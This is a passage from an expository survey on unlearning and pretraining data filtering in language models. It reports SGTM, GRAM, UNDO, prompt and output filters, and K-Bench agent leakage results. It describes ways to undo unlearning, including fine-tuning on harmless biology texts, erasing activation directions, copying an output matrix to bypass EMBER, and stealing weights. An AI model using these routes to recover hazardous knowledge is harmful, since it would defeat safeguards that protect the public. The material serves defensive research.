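The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved weights also absorb much of what unlabelled text teaches. In a made-up example, a prediction is r + f, where r is a retain weight and f is a forget weight. Both start at zero, and the correct prediction for the forget subject is 1. Labelled text can change only f. Suppose it has raised f to 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. Training on an unlabelled text about the subject then divides that error equally between the two weights, so deleting f leaves r at 0.05. If the developer had filtered out the labelled text instead, r would have risen to 1 from training on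 the unlabelled text. In a real network, the division is not equal. Shilov and colleagues found that forget-set text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others, even without masking.

They measured the leak in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the remaining weights learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

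In a second experiment, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter: biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter: biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
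| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training, or about 137 million. The SGTM model therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as the original training contained, and the RMU model about a tenth. This is good evidence that SGTM left little biology in the weights and that RMU left most of it.

SGTM needed 5 to 6% more compute to learn the same general knowledge, and some of its resistance may come from its models being slightly weaker overall. The models were also too small to test on WMDP, so all these results measure how well a model predicts text.

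### Larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a small module to every feed-forward layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Text on a subject always updates that subject's modules but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the modules removes the model's knowledge of that subject.

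Each model's score is the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to predict the text equally well, so a lower score means less capability. When only half of the text was labeled, models scored 0.60 on the forgotten subjects under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. A model can't score zero, because general knowledge of language helps it predict a virology paper.

With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and under both methods larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the forgotten subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge, which a filtered model cannot get elsewhere. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, since each method had only one training run at 2 and 5 billion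 weights. The relearning attack used only about half a million tokens at every size, so its share of the original training shrank as the models grew. The researchers also did not test whether later training to follow instructions weakens the separation.

Shilov and colleagues give a reason to expect filtering to get harder with scale. They cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training text, showing that the number of documents needed stays about the same as models grow. Both findings may hold, because the filtered model's average loss on a subject can be higher than an ordinary model's even if it still learns one dangerous procedure from a handful of missed documents.

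GRAM saves the most compute when a developer wants several versions of a model. Filtering requires a training run for each version, while GRAM produces them all from one run, so five versions take a fifth as much compute. But the full model still contains the knowledge, and turning a module's output back up from zero to one restores the subject. The knowledge is absent only from a copy without the module.

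### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering and masking come too late for a model that already exists. Lee and colleagues based a method for such models on their finding that a bilingual model kept a hidden head start in Korean after it was trained to copy an English model's outputs. They first unlearn a subject in the ordinary way, which may only hide it, and then train a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned model's output probabilities.

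The new model, called the student, never receives the old weights or activations. In the toy memory, misdirection left each answer v_i in place under a large offset. If the offset makes the final output the same for every question on the topic, the student learns to give that output and gets no signal about v_i. The training text can contain the forbidden facts. When a sentence gives the World Health Organization's founding year as 1948, ordinary training raises the probability of "1948", but the student learns to match the probabilities the unlearned model gives at that point.

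This protection depends on the unlearned model's outputs containing no trace of the knowledge. If the model still gives "1948" a slightly higher probability than "1949", the student can learn that difference. Flaws in the teacher seem to affect the student in practice. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, a method that trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. RMU also damaged addition and subtraction more, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

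A fresh student costs about as much to train as a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 plus a little noise. The student starts from these weights and copies the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of its retained ability or has gone through the training text once.

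More damage makes the student more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% as many training steps. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in steps, because every step also runs the unlearned model. UNDO also requires the original model to be trained first, so developers who can still filter the data before that first run would use much less compute by doing so.

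The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, using α = 0.25 and text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data. The models became more resistant to relearning biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers plausibly attribute the weaker results to the short repair, but nobody has yet shown that a full-length repair would do better on a model this size.

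### Knowledge from the prompt and from what remains

A model trained without text about a virus can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of hazardous biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining the two methods therefore covers a weakness of each, but every combination tested failed when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to information in the prompt too, and a distilled student has no obvious protection against it either.

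A model can also infer a deleted fact from an article that the filter leaves in. Masking has the same problem if nobody labels that article, since the article may differ too much from the labelled text for the reserved weights to absorb its content. Distillation passes on the ability to make the inference if the unlearned model still has it. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

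Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another study whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that a model needs particular facts to answer a virology question but hardly any to be abusive.

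### Reported use in released models

Filtering is the only one of these methods reported to be used in widely released models. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2025 documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data. They found that none of these documents explains precisely what the developer removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the filters resemble the one in *Deep Ignorance* or would withstand the same fine-tuning.

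Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. The paper treats it as an open question whether the findings about language models apply to such models.

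GRAM is still at the research stage. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes it as research that AE Studio conducted in collaboration with the company, and Roland and colleagues say they have not tested it in a production setting. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Lee and colleagues therefore propose adding an unlearning step before distillation, but they name no released model made this way.

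## Protecting a hosted model and a published one

The protection an unlearning method gives depends on what a user can do with the model. A chatbot user can only write prompts and read replies. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also send training text, which the provider uses to customise a model that stays on its servers. Some services connect the model to documents, databases and other tools, so it can use information that is not in its weights. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can do all of this, and can also edit activations, remove filters and train the model for as long as they can pay for the computing.

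### The case for unlearning behind an interface

Li and colleagues proposed that providers unlearn hazardous knowledge from a model before serving it, to keep that knowledge from chatbot users. Researchers later recovered biology answers from RMU models, but they had access to the weights. Their results show that RMU doesn't remove the knowledge, but it may still make the knowledge harder to extract through prompts, which would be enough to protect a hosted model.

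The two claims are still connected, because if the knowledge remains in the weights, an unusual prompt might reach it. The original evidence against this came from one automated attack on two questions. Li and colleagues present unlearning as one of several safeguards, some of which don't involve AI, such as screening all orders for synthetic DNA.

Hosting also lets the provider give different users different versions of the model. Under structured access, ordinary users get the unlearned model, while approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, get the original. Li and colleagues note that the provider must then verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do. They cite as a precedent OpenAI, which gave outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

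### Telling a model to forget

The easiest protection to apply is an instruction in the prompt. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that ask a model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. The aim was to test forecasts fairly, since a model asked to predict 2015 share prices may have been trained on text that reports them.

Across three large models, the prompts succeeded on average 82.5% of the time for facts, such as who is president, and 70.0% for word meanings, such as "TikTok" before the app existed. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time for the consequences of later events. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them had not yet begun. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70–72% of the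 time, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded 48–53% of the time.

The scoring was lenient. Questions about facts and consequences had two options, and any change of answer after the instruction counted as success. For word meanings, the reply only had to move closer to the older sense. A more basic problem is that the model has to know what happened after 2018 to leave it out. That is acceptable for a forecasting test, but the model can use that knowledge again as soon as someone deletes the instruction.

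### Does a filter count as unlearning?

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) argued that prompts and filters should be taken seriously. They prompted Llama 2 to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. In the version with 7 billion weights, this halved a score for familiarity with the books, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The prompt also cut accuracy on a common-sense test from 57.7% to 18.9%, whereas much longer fine-tuning left it at 55.7%.

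On TOFU, a one-line instruction had no effect, but a filter that searched the model's output for the forgotten authors' names blocked every answer about them when there were two and 92% when there were 20. It blocked no correct answers about other authors. A language model used as the filter could do much worse. With ten authors to forget, the small Llama model blocked nearly everything, and only 10% of the questions about other authors got a correct answer.

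Some researchers object to calling a filter unlearning because the data's influence stays in the model. Thaker and colleagues accept that filters do not satisfy retrain equivalence for the weights, and that TOFU's statistical comparison would distinguish their filtered model from a retrained one. They reply that nobody has shown fine-tuning to be more robust, and that users of a hosted model see only its outputs. They add that if the developer published the weights before the deletion request, no later change could recall the data. Unlearning for privacy therefore makes sense only when the weights have stayed private, and in that case a filter can protect the outputs just as well.

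That argument does not cover a developer who publishes a model's weights after unlearning. The recipient of the weights has no reason to run the filter, so only a change to the weights could help. Thaker and colleagues also assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't attempt a jailbreak, so their results provide little evidence about people looking for information on hazardous biology.

Later studies use filters as standard baselines. *GUARD* (2025), a separate method from GUARD-IT, lists output filtering among "training-free" unlearning methods. In *ICCU* (2026), a second language model filters the input by checking each question against a list of authors the main model is meant to forget. Whether filtering counts as unlearning matters most for the law. Barez and colleagues observe that privacy law treats data as either deleted or not, while existing checks can give only a probability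 that a model has lost it. A provider that relies on a filter knows that the model still contains the data.

### Fine-tuning services

A provider that trains models for its customers can screen the training text for hazardous content. But such a screen would have let through the ten biology texts that restored most of the answers an RMU model had lost, because the texts were harmless.

Li and colleagues suggest that the provider unlearn after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model. In their own experiment, fine-tuning after unlearning restored the model's cybersecurity scores. Unlearning last would avoid this, but the provider would have to repeat it for every customised model. It might also undo the customer's fine-tuning if that was on a related subject.

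### Agents with documents and tools

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, call tools and read the results before it answers. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, tested thirteen unlearning methods in such agents. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and made 1,000 of them the forget set. In each experiment, the secret details were in only one of four places: the weights, the prompt, a searchable text collection or a database. A query counted as a leak if the detail appeared anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, search results or final answer, or in a summary requested afterwards.

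Without unlearning, an agent built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights leaked the secret on 22% of queries when it was in the prompt, 60% when it was in the text collection and 86% when it was in the database. TOFU and similar tests do not detect these leaks because they examine only what the weights contain. Unlearning would not prevent the leaks either, because the secret was never in the weights.

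The database figure is less alarming than it looks because the tool is meant to return records, and a company that has to remove someone's data can delete the record. Many services also hide tool results from their users. The experiment still shows that a filter can give false reassurance. StaR, a method that removes secrets from the agent's reasoning, reduced the share of final answers containing the secret from 83% to 46%, but the overall leak rate stayed at 86% because the tool results still contained it.

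For secrets in the weights, the study also ran twenty published methods and scored each one as

score = (1 − leak) · (1 − |change on retained people|) · (1 − added failures)

Here "leak" counts partial disclosures in part, and "added failures" is the increase in the share of runs that the agent fails to complete properly. The last factor is needed for cases like gradient ascent on a Mistral model, where the model leaked nothing but the agent failed on every run, so the score was zero.

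The table gives scores for two of the methods, RMU and ELM, and for three points of comparison. "Failed" means the agent broke down on at least half of its runs.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| RMU | Failed | 0.726 | 0.530 |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| ECO with a perfect detector | Failed | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Trained without the forgotten people | 0.669 | 0.871 | 0.927 |

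Sixteen of the twenty methods failed on Llama, eleven on Mistral and five on Qwen. The Llama figures mean little, since the Llama agent already broke down on about half of its runs before any unlearning. A different method ranked first on each model, so a ranking on one model does not reliably predict the ranking on another. Some of the ports were also inexact, and ELM ran without one of its three losses.

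A multiple-choice test gives clearer evidence that the secrets stayed in the weights. After the Llama model was trained to answer "I don't know", it still picked the correct detail from four options 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a model never trained on those people. Testing only the agent would have shown almost no leaks, because 98% of its runs broke down.

ECO came closest to the goal. It leaves any secret in the weights in place, but replaces the name in a question with noise before the model processes it. On Llama, this cut leaks to 0.5% or less wherever the secret was stored. But Yu and colleagues told the software which questions were about forgotten people, whereas a real service would need a detector, which would make mistakes. The noise also disrupted the Llama agent's database searches on those questions, raising its failure rate from 9% to 73%.

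*K-Bench* also tried LEACE, but the directions it found were too weak to pass the software's threshold, so it left every activation unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show how well linear erasure would work on an agent when the directions are strong enough to be erased.

### The four levels compared

The next table compares these results with those of earlier experiments. The researchers fine-tuned their own copies of the weights, so the third column applies only if the provider accepts the training text.

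| Protection | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Retrieval and tools | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time eraser or filter | Partial: GUARD-IT recognised 86% of forget-set questions, and 74% inside jailbreak templates | Unclear: the provider can keep it running, but these studies did not test it | Varies: ECO nearly stopped leaks with a perfect detector, StaR did not reduce database leaks | None: the user can switch it off |
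| Misdirection | Good on WMDP: RMU brought biology down to 31%, and an automated attack failed on two questions | Weak: ten harmless biology texts raised the RMU model's score from 30% to 62% | Partial: circuit breaking, a related method, hindered answers based on hazardous abstracts in the prompt | Weak: removing directions from the activations restored the full biology score |
| Weight editing | Depends on the question: Llama after PISCES answered 5% of open questions but 52% of multiple-choice ones | Mixed: SNMF with EMBER held relearned accuracy to 35%, where chance is 25% | None for facts outside the weights | Mixed: as for fine-tuning, and on Gemma a user could bypass EMBER by copying the output matrix |
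| Absence from training | Good: filtered models scored about chance when they did not see the answer options | Best of the four: relearning took 1.5 to 13 times as much text as after RMU | Weak: filtered models answered well from hazardous abstracts | Best of the four: fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored no biology, so an attacker needs hazardous text |

No row in the table is strong in every column. Even keeping knowledge out of training fails once a document gives the model the facts. The provider of a hosted model can respond by controlling which documents the model searches, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no such control because users choose their own documents and tools.

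Li and colleagues concede that malicious actors can trivially reintroduce unlearned information when a model's weights are downloadable, and that their work leaves this risk unaddressed if open models catch up with closed ones. A closed model faces the same risk if its weights leak. Structured access makes a leak more dangerous, because the provider has to keep the original model for its approved users, and a thief would take that one instead of the unlearned version.

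### Knowledge that defenders need too

A virologist who develops vaccines and someone who wants to spread a disease may need the same facts about how a virus infects cells. Li and colleagues think this overlap is greatest in cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves both attack and defence. An AI system that recognises unusual network traffic could help a power company detect an intrusion, or help the intruder imitate normal traffic. They think biology has more knowledge that is mainly offensive, such as the history of weapons programmes, which a developer could remove with little harm to medicine. In practice, RMU was not that selective, since it reduced scores on introductory virology to chance.

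Removal can also have unintended effects. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might propose another that uses different materials. Partly for this reason, they consider privacy requests a more promising use of unlearning than controlling capabilities, because a privacy request names specific data and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone.

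How much defenders lose depends largely on whether the provider can undo the removal. With a filter, an adapter or a separate module such as GRAM's, the provider can restore the knowledge for an approved laboratory within minutes, and the laboratory loses little more than the time it takes to prove its identity. But a thief can restore the knowledge by the same means. If the developer kept the subject out of training altogether, there is no version of the model with that knowledge for a thief to steal or for the provider to give a vaccine researcher.

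Retrieval could partly solve this problem for the researcher. Filtered models can use hazardous abstracts in the prompt, so a provider could keep the subject out of the weights and give only approved users access to a library of such papers. But answering a question from the one relevant abstract is much easier than working on a research problem that no paper has solved.
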